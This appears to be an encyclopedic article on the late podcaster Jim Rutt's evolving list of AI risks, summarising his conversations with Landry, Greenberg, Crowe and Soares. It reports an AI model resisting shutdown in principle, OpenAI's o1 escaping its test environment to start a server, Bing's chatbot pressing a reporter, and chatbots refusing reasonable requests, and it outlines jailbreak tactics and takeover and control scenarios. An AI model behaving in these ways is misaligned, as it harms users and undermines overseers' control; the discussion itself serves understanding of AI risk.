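# Jim Rutt's taxonomy of AI risks

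## Who Jim Rutt was and how his list of AI risks grew

Jim Rutt's taxonomy of AI risks is a list of ways artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm. Jim Rutt (1953–2026), an American businessman and podcast host, developed it in podcast conversations between March 2023 and March 2024. He thought that "AI risk" had come to mean several different dangers, and that the press in particular confused them. His list began with three risks, and a year later he counted nine, although only eight are easy to tell apart. They range from a machine that kills everyone to a public that can no longer judge what is true.

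Rutt came to the subject from business. He ran technology operations for the Thomson Corporation, and in 1999 he became chief executive of Network Solutions, which at the time operated the .com, .net and .org domains. He negotiated its $15 billion sale to Verisign the following year. He then did research at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, and chaired it from 2009 through 2012, according to his own biography on his newsletter's site. He hosted The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast of long interviews, and helped found Game B, a movement for a different kind of civilization. He died on 27 May 2026. According to Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt*, he had learned in late autumn that he had brain cancer, and he kept working on a book about Game B and on new podcast episodes until the end of his life.

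Rutt had long been familiar with worries about machines cleverer than people. In *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, an interview from autumn 2025, he recalled a talk at Santa Fe in February 2009 by Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. About two months later he sat on the floor of the Singularity Institute's group house in San Jose, arguing with Salamon, her colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In 2023 he signed the one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 he became chairman of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, which hopes to make a computer "wake up", and he acknowledged that doing this badly might bring an AI catastrophe closer.

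### The ladder and the other terms

Rutt ranked AI systems by ability in *Vance Crowe Interviews Jim Rutt on AI Risk*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show guest-hosted by the podcaster Vance Crowe. The lowest level was narrow AI, which does one kind of task. Rutt pointed out that a chess program on a phone can beat the world champion but can't play checkers. He placed large language models such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what words come next, a little higher. He called them "broad AI" because they do many jobs, though all in language, pictures and the like. Later in the same conversation, though, he told Crowe that narrow AI "is the AI we have today", and when he warned about narrow AI he generally meant all the AI then in use, including chatbots.

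The next level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across almost all human tasks. Rutt mentioned the Turing test, in which a person chats by keyboard for 20 minutes and tries to guess whether they are talking to a human or a machine. In one of his favorite tests, which he credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to make a cup of coffee in a random American kitchen. The highest level is superintelligence (ASI), AI that outperforms people, perhaps vastly, at every cognitive task. In a fast takeoff, or "foom", AI designs better AI and gets from AGI to superintelligence within hours, days or months.

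People already disagreed about whether a given system was narrow or general AI. The Jim Rutt Show's *Forrest Landry Part 1* dates from 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. In it, the philosopher Forrest Landry distinguished narrow from general AI by the number of domains a system can respond in. A medical chatbot is narrow, and so is a robot that operates only on one factory floor. GPT-4 could handle images as well as text, so Landry was willing to call it general "in this specific sense". Rutt found its exam results astounding but still sided with researchers who expected AGI to need other methods on top of neural networks.

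Two more ideas come from Rutt's thinking about society. A multipolar trap is a competition in which each side must do something harmful because its rivals may do it first, as when a country arms itself because its neighbor might. Rutt and his associates called the present political and economic order Game A, and thought it self-destructive and full of such traps. Game B is their cooperative alternative. Denizen's podcast episode *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall* presents the two men as its founders, and the episode's outline traces the movement to an attempt at a political party, the Emancipation Party. The writer Jonathan Rowson, a four-time guest on Rutt's show, cautioned in an obituary note that Game B was "by no means entirely Jim's idea".

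### Three clumps, March 2023

Rutt sorted AI risk into "three big clumps" in *Forrest Landry Part 2*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show released on 4 April 2023. He and Landry recorded it on 31 March, 17 days after GPT-4 came out, and Rutt had already written four programs that used the model. Popular coverage of AI exasperated him, and he compared it to "listening to grandpa talk about rock and roll in 1959". He offered the clumps so that people would stop confusing one danger with another.

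Takeover risk is the danger that an unaligned superintelligence, one whose goals are not ours, kills or subjugates humanity. Rutt called it "Yudkowsky risk". Misuse risk is the danger that people deliberately use AI far short of superintelligence to do harm. His main example was China's surveillance state, and he said he had been pushing this point for years. Acceleration risk is the danger that AI speeds up an already destructive social and economic order, even if nobody intends harm.

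The three clumps differ in who does the damage. In a takeover, the AI itself does it. In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm deliberately. Acceleration can do damage without a hostile AI or a malicious person, even if the AI works just as its makers hoped. Rutt identified this risk by supposing that the other two had been prevented. Even if regulators stopped the worst deliberate abuses and everyone agreed not to build a superintelligence, AI would still increase the speed and capacity of businesses and states that multipolar traps were already pushing into bad behavior. The best reason for keeping the clumps separate seems to be that a remedy for one doesn't address the other two.

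Landry divided the risks differently. He called takeover "instrumental convergence risk" and grouped misuse and acceleration as "inequity issues", because he saw both as ways AI destabilizes society and lets one group gain power over another. He added a third category, "substrate needs convergence". Making machines takes temperatures far too high for living cells, and machines run better in cold, dry, sterile surroundings. Landry argued that as technology and the institutions built on it compete and grow, the resulting choices remake the planet to suit machines, over a hundred years or more. Rutt objected that the world's few hundred chip factories would probably fit in less than 100 square miles, and that farming had done far more environmental damage than computing.

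### Six risks, then seven, June 2023

Landry's argument still ended up on Rutt's list. In *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023), a 1 June episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking, Greenberg asked about five types of risk and Rutt said there were now six. He began with the clumps from March, in the same order. He now credited acceleration risk to Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks and writes about threats to civilization. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Superorganism*, Hagens introduces a conversation with Schmachtenberger about how AI adds to existing global risks and may also accelerate the whole dynamic that produced them.

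Two of the additions came from Landry. The first, capacity loss, is the decline of human skill and judgment as people hand tasks and decisions to AI, and it could happen even if nobody ever builds AGI. The second is the loss of habitat to machines, which Rutt included although he said he was not sure he believed it. The remaining addition, that people would live further removed from reality, was Rutt's own, though he said it came out of talking with Schmachtenberger and perhaps Landry. Someone whose AI agent reads the internet for them has one more layer between themselves and other people, and cheap AI-built virtual worlds could add several more.

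Greenberg then tried to find gaps in Rutt's list. He described a scenario he had heard from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which competing AIs slowly come to run society without any sudden takeover. Rutt called this "more or less identical" to capacity loss. Greenberg had understood capacity loss as people forgetting how to do things, such as write essays, whereas he was worried about who ends up in control. Rutt admitted that he hadn't focused on control, but thought his item implied it.

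Greenberg also asked about a company growing so large that it does most of the world's cognitive labor. Rutt doubted at first that a single winner would emerge. He changed his mind after imagining a firm that learned before everyone else how to produce films, books and short videos with AI, much as hedge funds build their own trading technology. He immediately added one company dominating a field to his list as the seventh risk.

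### Eight risks, or nine, March 2024

The Jim Rutt Show published the Crowe interview on 27 March 2024. People had been asking Rutt for some time to go through the whole list, and he used the occasion to add four items, naming no outside source for any of them:

- Loss of jobs and growing economic inequality.
- The "flood of sludge", meaning cheap AI-generated material that exists to capture attention for advertisers or to spread falsehoods. Rutt had used the phrase with Greenberg too, but had not given it a place among the six.
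- Epistemic decay, the loss of a society's ability to tell what is true. Rutt also said "epistemological decay".
- Governance, by which he meant that legislatures and governments are not up to dealing with the other items.

Rutt's 2024 list dropped habitat loss, life further removed from reality and the dominant company, without explanation. He still recommended personal AI agents as a filter against junk, but no longer counted them as a danger, as he had in 2023. Capacity loss was about skills again and no longer included the question of control that Greenberg had raised.

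The numbering is harder to reconstruct. Crowe asked early on about laws, so Rutt skipped to governance, which he called his eighth issue, and they never went back to a strict order. Rutt numbered only five items aloud. He gave no numbers to jobs, sludge and acceleration, which are presumably three, four and seven in some order, for a total of eight. Near the end, Rutt said he had "snuck one in" without renumbering and really had nine, but he did not say which one he had added. It could be the multipolar trap, which he discussed at some length, but he described that as a driver of civilization's troubles and never as an item on the list.

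Crowe also had trouble keeping count. He thought they had covered seven of the eight risks when Rutt had named five, and he remarked that the items blended into one another. Rutt agreed that his list was "not as clear as it could be". When he talked to Soares in autumn 2025, Rutt thought his podcast on the subject had listed seven.

In the table, numbers are Rutt's own, a dash means the item was not on his list, and brackets mark an inference from the order in which he spoke.

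| Danger | Where Rutt got it | 31 March 2023 | 1 June 2023 | 27 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a superintelligence | Yudkowsky | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Misuse of existing AI | Rutt himself | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Acceleration of Game A | Schmachtenberger | 3 | 3 | no number |
| Capacity loss | Landry | – | 4 | 5 |
| Loss of habitat to machines | Landry | – | (5) | – |
| Life at further removes from reality | Rutt, in talks with Schmachtenberger and Landry | – | 6 | – |
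| One company dominating a field | Rutt, prompted by Greenberg | – | 7 | – |
| Jobs and inequality | no source named | – | – | no number |
| Flood of sludge | no source named | – | – | no number |
| Epistemic decay | no source named | – | – | 6 |
| Governance | no source named | – | – | 8 |

Takeover, misuse and acceleration are in every version, and capacity loss is in the last two. Every other item appears only once. The later items also do not follow the rule that made the original clumps tidy. People produce sludge on purpose, so it could count as misuse. Epistemic decay is partly a result of sludge and propaganda. Weak governance is one reason the other dangers go unchecked, and it would exist without AI.

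### Other classifications

Researchers were sorting the same dangers at about the same time, and more systematically. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, June 2023) uses four categories: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs, with causes described as intentional, structural, accidental and internal. Malicious use and rogue AIs correspond closely to Rutt's misuse and takeover. The AI race overlaps with his acceleration risk, but Hendrycks and colleagues worry that competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them, whereas Rutt's point holds even for AI that works well. They also include accidents, such as a developer leaking a dangerous model, which Rutt did not list. They treat propaganda and dependence on AI as hazards within larger categories, while Rutt listed the loss of shared truth and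 the loss of skill separately. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) starts from six risks. Two are forms of misuse (cyberattacks, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons), two are sudden and gradual loss of human control over AI, and the last two are environmental and geopolitical. Chin then describes them along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether humans or AIs cause it, and whether it follows directly or as a knock-on effect. Rutt's clumps combine intent and agency in a single label, and his later items mix direct harms with knock-on ones. Chin's scheme has headings for cyberattacks and gradual loss of control, which Rutt never listed separately, but none for the loss of shared truth or human skill.

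## Takeover by a superintelligence

Takeover came first in every version of Rutt's list, although he did not think it was the most likely disaster. He described it most fully to Crowe in March 2024, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 231*. In his scenario, people build an AI 1.1 times as smart as a human and ask it to design its replacement, which is 1.3 times as smart as a human. That machine designs one twice as smart as a human, and the next three are 5, 100 and 1,000 times as smart. Rutt said the last machine would compare to a human roughly as a human compares to an ant.

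### How long the chain takes

Rutt's figures changed with each telling. In March 2023, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, the machine went from 1.1 to a billion times human intelligence in six hours and killed everyone by the end of the afternoon. In June, on Clearer Thinking, the worst case was a machine that reached a million times human intelligence in six hours, after passing through 1.5, 3, 9 and 100 times. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody can measure whether one mind is exactly 1.3 times as smart as another. The important quantity is the time each design takes. Five designs in six hours would take an average of 72 minutes each. Rutt told Crowe that a slow takeoff would take years or even centuries.

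The chain he gave Crowe also takes five designs. If each takes equally long, the total is five times the length of one. But smarter designers might work faster. Suppose a machine twice as smart as a person needs half the time, one five times as smart needs a fifth, and so on. The total is then 1/1.1 + 1/1.3 + 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/100, or about 2.4 times what a human-level designer would need for one design.

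| Time a human-level designer needs for one design | Total if every design takes that long | Total if smarter designers work proportionally faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 1 month | 5 months | 2.4 months |
| 2 years | 10 years | 4.8 years |

On this assumption, growing intelligence only halves the total design time. The first two designs, both produced by machines barely better than people, take about 70 percent of it. The danger of a fast takeoff therefore depends mostly on how long those early designs take. If a human-level design takes two years, people would have more than four years to observe the early machines before one five times as smart as people arrived, and then about five months before the last. If it takes one hour, they would have a little over two hours to observe the early machines.

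In *EP 327*, on 15 October 2025, Rutt and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discussed reasons to expect AI to advance in slow steps and reasons to expect fast ones. Soares said that training a modern AI means adjusting trillions of numbers over the course of a year, which suggests slow steps. But he also said that training uses about as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb. He thought this inefficiency meant that one good idea could make AI development dramatically cheaper and faster. Rutt had made a similar guess in 2015 or 2016, when he and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel roughly estimated that a human-level AI built on symbols and logic might need only a thousand ordinary processor cores and less than a megawatt of power.

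Soares did not think the danger required a fast takeoff. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, a fictional AI called Sable takes over the world in about two years and becomes vastly superintelligent only afterwards. He called the intelligence explosion "not load bearing" for the argument. If he is right, a slower takeoff would give people time to react but would not by itself make them safe.

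### Paperclips, Asimov and open models

Rutt illustrated the harm with the paperclip maximizer, a story in which a superintelligence told to run a paperclip factory as well as possible kills everyone and turns the Earth into paperclips. He told Crowe on The Jim Rutt Show that Yudkowsky invented the story. Rutt's attribution is doubtful, since writers usually credit the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a paperclip-making superintelligence in a 2003 essay.

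The reasoning behind the story is called instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for many of the same means. An AI told to make paperclips and an AI told to cure cancer would both get further with more money and computing power. Soares told Rutt that a capable AI would resist shutdown even without a human survival instinct, because it can't reach its objective when it is off. It would resist having its objective changed for the same reason. The argument also depends on the orthogonality thesis, which Landry explained in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*. According to this thesis, a system's intelligence is independent of its goals, so a smarter machine is not automatically kinder.

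Crowe suggested fixed rules like those of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots may not harm a human or let one come to harm. Rutt called this "the first grader level" of a solution. He argued that a program is a pattern in a computer's memory, which human hackers can already alter, and that a superintelligence would be a far better hacker than any human. This explains how a machine could remove a rule, but not why it would want to. Instrumental convergence implies that a machine that really valued human safety would protect that value from tampering.

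Soares's better objection was that nobody knows how to give a machine a chosen value. Developers train an AI until it behaves well, but they can't be sure what it has come to pursue. He compared this to evolution, which in a loose sense trained people only to pass on their genes. People came to like tasty food, which kept them healthy until they were able to invent foods like Oreo cookies. An AI might likewise develop preferences that lead it to behave well in training but differently once it has more options.

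Rutt leaned toward developing advanced AI in the open, though he called the question unsettled. OpenAI had once argued that outsiders could check open models for safety, but had since come to fear that openness would help the wrong people. Rutt favored openness mainly because he distrusted small closed organizations, and he named the Chinese army and the US National Security Agency. He also thought the technology wouldn't stay secret. On Clearer Thinking he said that the code for building language models was already public and that a single cryptocurrency millionaire could pay for the rest. He said an open letter asking for a six-month pause was "like a mouse pissing on the blade of a bulldozer". These are reasonable points about power and enforcement, but they fit badly with his fear of a fast takeoff, because if one careless developer can start one, open models increase the number of developers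 who might.

### His forecasts, and how they have held up

In June 2023, Rutt said on Clearer Thinking that the consensus estimate for this kind of AGI was perhaps 20 years away, though some people said five. He saw "zero risk" of a takeover coming directly from a language model. On The Jim Rutt Show in March 2024, he gave his own estimate of 10 to 20 years, or 2034 to 2044, and doubted those who said three to five. He also said he had never come across a convincing plan for preserving humanity through a fast takeoff. Both times he wanted more funding, including public funding, for research on the problem.

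Other people's forecasts have swung widely since then. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, said they shortened in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and lengthened again later that year. One of Wiblin's guests gave a median date of 2038, near the middle of Rutt's range, for AI that could take over the world or at least double the pace of science. The guest could not rule out its arrival in nine months, but he also argued that a superintelligence built inside a data center might lack the practical abilities to transform the economy immediately.

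Some evidence for an earlier date comes from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) put the longest horizon at about one hour and found that horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, the longest horizon would reach a working month, about 167 hours, by the middle of 2029, well before the earliest date in Rutt's range.

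METR's tasks were largely software. Rutt's AGI had to match people at almost everything, including making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a long time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence of that. But his path to takeover requires a machine that can do AI research, not one that can make coffee, and much of AI research is programming. If the trend holds, 10 to 20 years looks too long an estimate for the part of AGI that matters most to takeover.

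It is less clear whether the chain of AIs building better successors has started. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* says that AI is "maybe" starting to build itself, but still struggles to run a business. Wiblin found the evidence of acceleration impressive but less decisive than it first looks, partly because models had trouble with complex real-world tasks. Even good results on programming tasks wouldn't show that a machine can choose the research, carry it out and produce a better successor without people.

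### What a language model lacks

Rutt based his "zero risk" on how language models work. On the day GPT-4 came out, he called such a model "a pure reactor" in a conversation with Landry on The Jim Rutt Show. Text goes in, passes through the network once, and more text comes out. He said the model had no agency, and he cited a theory of consciousness under which such a network scores exactly zero. He suggested that fear of a future GPT-6 rising up might be nonsensical.

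Landry replied that consciousness was irrelevant to safety and that agency can come from outside. A child who is told that they are a math person may spend their life winning math competitions. We would say they had agency, even though somebody else gave them the goal. In the same way, a network told to make paperclips could interpret everything it encountered afterwards in light of that instruction.

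Later developments have supported Landry's reply more than Rutt's premise. By June 2023 Rutt was pointing to AutoGPT, a program that added memory to a language model. Reasoning models then began to write out long chains of intermediate steps and build on them, so the whole system's work could no longer be described as a single pass through the network. As late as October 2025 Soares could say that AI agents didn't work yet. That month the programmer Andrej Karpathy called them "slop", and two months later, according to Wiblin, he was calling them "alien tools". Part of Rutt's description still held. In *EP 334 Worldviews*, a later conversation with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, he still called language models "entirely static", because they don't go on learning while people use them.

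By 2025 Rutt had also described an indirect danger from language models. He told Soares in *EP 327* that he would still bet against their becoming superintelligent, but wouldn't stake everything on it. Nobody had designed them to write computer code or reason about scientific theory, yet they were learning to do both. In August 2025 he judged that the two best models, properly supervised, had reached the level of a middling doctoral student. He thought a model as good as a junior professor that could also program might discover a different and more dangerous kind of AI, a possibility he called the "keyhole". It is little comfort that this technically leaves "zero risk" intact, since the danger would come from what the language model designed.

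His work on machine consciousness also fits poorly with his 2023 argument. He had counted the absence of consciousness as a reason not to worry, yet the institute he chaired from June 2025 aimed to make machines conscious. He told Soares that a computer that became conscious might form its own goals and decide to be a playground bully "multiplied by a thousand". By *EP 334*, Rutt was chairman emeritus and Bach was chairman. In that episode, Rutt argued that intelligence and consciousness are largely separate, citing Waymo's self-driving car as highly intelligent but not conscious at all. That supports Landry's point, because a machine wouldn't have to be conscious to be dangerous.

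### The argument with Soares

Rutt and Soares agreed more than they disagreed. Both had signed the 2023 extinction statement, as had hundreds of prominent people in AI. Soares and Yudkowsky thought the statement was a severe understatement. Soares said that a nuclear weapon has no goals of its own and never tries to escape or make itself more explosive.

Rutt also told Soares about the 2009 discussion at the group house in San Jose, where he remembered Yudkowsky saying that six weeks alone in a room would be enough to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals people want it to have, with a mathematical proof. Soares, who wasn't there, cautioned that people had often misunderstood Yudkowsky. Rutt had argued for a fast takeoff that day because human minds are so limited. People can hold only about four to seven things in mind, and many of their memories are false. He had also been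 a phone hacker in the 1970s, and his real skill was talking people into things they weren't supposed to do. He reasoned that a smart enough computer could do the same without having to break into anything.

In 2025 Rutt pressed Soares on whether AI was as opaque as the book claimed, since researchers were learning to find meaningful patterns inside neural networks. Soares acknowledged the discoveries. Anthropic, for example, had found a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, and when it strengthened that pattern, Claude brought up the bridge in every conversation. But Soares said nobody could explain in detail why Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, perhaps a hundred times smaller than current models, had declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter and tried to break up his marriage. He argued that models were growing faster than anyone's understanding of them. Rutt proposed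 that MIRI define a "Soares threshold", the level of understanding that would make it worry less. The request was fair, because a tool might reliably detect deception long before anyone could explain a whole conversation, and Soares did not say how much that would reassure him.

Rutt then suggested that a model's apparent wish to stay switched on might echo 3,500 years of human writing. Soares answered with the example of a doctor's note that records a dose of epinephrine and then the result. The doctor only has to observe the result and write it down, but a model predicting the next word has to know what epinephrine does. Predicting text can therefore take more understanding than writing it, and training on human text doesn't limit a model to human ability.

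That is a good answer on ability, but it doesn't settle whether the wants are real. Soares used "want" in a thin sense. The chess computer Deep Blue "wanted" to keep its queen in the sense that it reliably defended it, whatever went on inside. He gave a newer example from a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The testers had forgotten to start the server that o1 was supposed to break into, so o1 got out of its test environment, started the server itself and made it send back the data. Soares thought o1 had learned this persistence from solving math problems. Rutt's objection is much weaker under this definition, because a model that resists shutdown counts as wanting to avoid it, even if it is imitating science fiction.

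Rutt also said that ChatGPT could do a 30-minute job fairly well but not a 30-hour one, because it lacked consistent wants over time. If he is right, success on longer and longer tasks is a warning that models may be developing such wants, though a model's finishing a long software task doesn't show that it wants anything beyond finishing that task.

Rutt's most hopeful suggestion was that an AI well short of superintelligence might solve alignment for us. His example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding program, which had solved a problem that skeptics once thought might be too hard even for a superintelligence. Soares replied that protein folding had many solved examples and a way to check new answers, while alignment has neither. He also argued that an AI able to solve alignment would probably be able to notice that its own preferences differed from ours. Rutt saw "a little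 bit of sleight of hand" in this argument because it assumed that a lesser AI would have preferences of its own and act on them. Soares predicted that an AI's drives become more coherent as its ability grows, and cited o1 as an early sign. They did not resolve the disagreement.

### A treaty or a priesthood

Soares wanted an international treaty to stop the race to superintelligence. A body set up under the treaty would monitor specialized AI chips and cap the size of new models, though existing ones could keep running. Operators of any site with more than the equivalent of eight H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost over $100,000, would have to show what they were using them for. The treaty would also ban much of the research on making AI smarter than people, especially research on making such AI run on a few ordinary computers.

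This sounded like tyranny to Rutt, and a ban on research sounded like a ban on thinking. Soares answered that governments already stop people from enriching uranium in their basements, and few people feel oppressed by it. He also recalled that the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to keep the nuclear chain reaction secret from the Nazis. Rutt pointed out that the Americans had the bomb within a few years anyway.

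Rutt tentatively concluded that the treaty would be a mistake because it would fail. He argued that companies and governments were caught in races they couldn't easily leave, and that a doomed campaign would take attention away from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. He proposed a "priesthood of the power supply", which he called "a Rutt original". Its members would supervise every facility able to generate a megawatt or more, and the power going into any data center with more than eight H100s. If they believed that someone was doing something dangerous, they could use secret codes to cut the data center's connections, and then the electricity to a region or the whole world. Rutt thought countries might accept this arrangement because it would otherwise let AI keep advancing, but he admitted that it would be almost as hard to agree on as a ban.

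Rutt's earlier arguments count against this proposal. The priests would be people, and in 2009 he warned that a clever enough machine could talk people into anything. They would also have to notice the danger in time, which is plausible if each step of the chain takes two years but hopeless if it takes an hour. The human-level AI that he and Goertzel imagined would use less than a megawatt and no H100s. Soares's treaty is at least meant to address that case, by banning the research that would lead to it.

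Soares thought the priesthood was even less likely to work than a ban. He also rejected the idea that the two dangers compete for attention, since in his experience politicians who understand that AI can be powerful start to worry about both. He argued that anyone who thinks a ban would be good but unattainable should say so before proposing something weaker. Rutt didn't pursue the point and ended the conversation by telling Soares "I'm on your side," despite any differences on the details.

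## Deliberate misuse and the speeding up of Game A

Rutt's second danger, people doing harm with existing AI, was already happening, whereas takeover would require a machine that nobody had yet built. He told Crowe on The Jim Rutt Show that this misuse was "scarier in the short term". He said China had millions of cameras, could track every phone, and could use AI to work out who was meeting whom. A year earlier he had described to Landry a system that sends a police officer to harass anyone with an estimated 25 percent chance of joining a demonstration. He didn't assume the West was immune, and on Clearer Thinking he pointed to London's cameras, which he thought nobody had yet connected to the best AI.

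Several of his other examples involved persuasion or fraud. Rutt considered advertising "pollution of the meme space". He thought language models might eventually write ads that people could hardly resist, though he said he didn't know whether that was possible. He also gave Crowe a vague account of an employee who wired $5 million after a video call with a computer-generated copy of the company's chief financial officer. Hong Kong police had described a similar case that February, with a loss of about $25 million. Rutt advised families to agree on a code word, so that a parent who hears that a daughter needs bail money can check who is calling.

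The most serious example was biological weapons. Rutt worried that a chatbot might tell someone how to splice Ebola into the common cold. Crowe asked whether companies could block such questions. Rutt gave them credit for trying but expected a permanent arms race. A person can break a dangerous question into parts that look harmless and combine the answers by hand. Crowe added that people can pretend to be writing a movie script. Attackers can also write a program that tries one trick after another on the model.

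Rutt's deeper reason was that nobody can list in advance everything a company should block. He doubted that anyone looking at Intel's first microprocessor in the early 1970s could have predicted ChatGPT. Similarly, the materials and methods for sale online combine in more ways than any list of forbidden topics can cover. Companies that try to fill the gaps with broad rules, which Rutt called "nanny rails", refuse reasonable requests.

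This is a good argument that some misuse will get past safeguards, but the safeguards can still be worth having. Daniel Schmachtenberger told Hagens that people who want to do terrible things have often lacked the technical skill and organization to do them, and that "we have been saved by this". Anything that keeps the work difficult preserves some of that protection. Open models make this harder because, as Greenberg pointed out, a company can monitor a closed model and cut off abusers, while anyone can run an open one unobserved. Rutt said he was not very worried, mainly because he thought nobody could stop the technology, but even if he is right, that is no reason to expect less harm.

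### Elections and biological weapons

Rutt suspected that the 2024 US presidential election might go to whichever side was better at personalized AI propaganda. Later experiments support him on the power of AI persuasion, but much less on personalization. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Additional training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better prompting up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using a larger model both mattered less. The training and prompting worked by getting models to give more information, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

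*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gives its main finding in its title. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that earlier experiments had moved attitudes by 10 percentage points or more, and reports sizable effects on political behavior. The effects on behavior matter because people who change their minds don't always act differently.

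These experiments allow a rough estimate of what Rutt's scenario would have taken in 2024, though none of them measured that election. Donald Trump would have lost if Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin had all gone the other way. He won those states by a combined 230,000 votes or so, which means about 115,000 people in the right places would have had to switch sides. If we generously assume that an AI conversation changes one person's vote in ten, a campaign would have needed about 1.15 million conversations, or one for every 14 people who voted in those states. A campaign could easily send that many messages, but it would be harder to get that many people to argue politics with a chatbot, and there is no good evidence that either campaign did. Rutt's prediction looks wrong for 2024, though the same experiments make it more plausible for later elections.

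The best evidence on biology is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Models already outscored experts on written questions about planning and troubleshooting experiments, but a novice may not know what to ask or may be unable to carry out correct instructions by hand. Earlier laboratory studies had involved ten people or fewer. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices and found that AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

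That counts against the simplest version of Rutt's fear, in which a chatbot turns an amateur into a weapon maker. But it provides little evidence about skilled users, and the models date from mid-2025. The AI company Anthropic was already more cautious in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Rutt's own example, a cold virus carrying Ebola, would presumably be harder to make than a known weapon.

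### Harm without misuse

Rutt's third danger would remain even if all this abuse stopped, because it starts with competition. He told Crowe that commercial artists, whether or not they liked the technology, had to adopt image generators such as Midjourney or lose work to those who did. Companies and armies are in the same multipolar trap.

Once everyone has adopted AI, everyone works faster. Rutt found that he wrote software at least three times as fast with ChatGPT, so jobs that had not been worth automating became worthwhile at a third of the cost. Nvidia had just announced its Blackwell chips, along with tools to help its suppliers design components and its customers design data centers. Rutt called this a "triple speed up", because AI was also speeding up the production of AI. If the economy was already heading toward ecological collapse or an engineered plague, speeding it up brings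 the disaster closer, even when the AI works as intended.

Rutt credited this argument to Schmachtenberger, who set it out at length in a conversation that Hagens recorded on 4 May 2023. Rutt had listed the danger five weeks earlier, so he had presumably heard it from Schmachtenberger in their own talks. Schmachtenberger called the many connected threats to civilization the "metacrisis". A superintelligence that escaped control would be one more threat, but AI in the hands of ordinary companies and governments was "an accelerant to all of them". He thought AI was unusual because it improves almost every other technology. It can help design drones, medicines, bioweapons and better chips for the next AI, whereas owning a nuclear weapon doesn't make anyone better at designing drones.

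His clearest example was mining, where companies leave some deposits in the ground because they cost slightly too much to extract. If AI makes extraction more efficient, those deposits become profitable, and companies dig them up. This is a case of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it. Hagens concluded that the electricity and water AI consumes matter less than the other consumption it speeds up.

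Schmachtenberger agreed that AI might also help with fusion power or cancer. He didn't expect the benefits to cancel the harm, because developers who focus on opportunities get to market first and earn the money to lobby governments, while those who take the risks seriously spend their money on safety or decide not to build. He expected society to get "all the opportunities and all the risks".

### Sixty years or thirty

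Rutt told Crowe that, at a rough guess, Game A might last as long as 60 years before it destroyed itself. If AI doubled the pace, that would fall to 30 years. He offered this as a supposition, and it is best read as an illustration.

The calculation assumes that a fixed amount of change remains before collapse and that AI speeds up all of it. If AI can't speed up half of it, because forests and oceans decline at their own rate, the time left is 30 years plus 15, or 45. The calculation also assumes that Game A is heading for collapse at all. People who haven't accepted this see a faster Game A as just economic growth, and Rutt acknowledged that the danger isn't obvious to them.

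Rutt also assumed, without saying so, that remedies don't speed up as much as the dangers. Suppose fixing Game A would take 50 years at the present pace.

| What AI does | Years until collapse | Years until the remedy is ready | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 50 | 10 years to spare |
| Doubles the pace of both | 30 | 25 | 5 years to spare |
| Doubles the danger, speeds up the remedy by a fifth | 30 | 42 | 12 years late |
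| Doubles the danger only | 30 | 50 | 20 years late |

If both speed up equally, the remedy still arrives in time, so the argument depends on them speeding up at different rates. There are reasons to expect that they will. A company can adopt a new model in an afternoon, whereas rivals have to trust each other to make a treaty. Rutt told Landry that perhaps a few hundred thousand people at most were working on better ways of living together, and he didn't expect them to be close to finished by 2027 or 2028.

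War was the hardest obstacle to leaving the growth race. By late 2022, Rutt had concluded that no country could safely leave while its neighbors might attack, because military power depends on economic and technical power. Leaving would take what he called "deep peace", a condition in which nobody even considers war. He thought this might require an end to all government secrets and a shared willingness to punish any country that cheated. He told Greenberg that he didn't know how to achieve it.

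### Whether outsiders gain more

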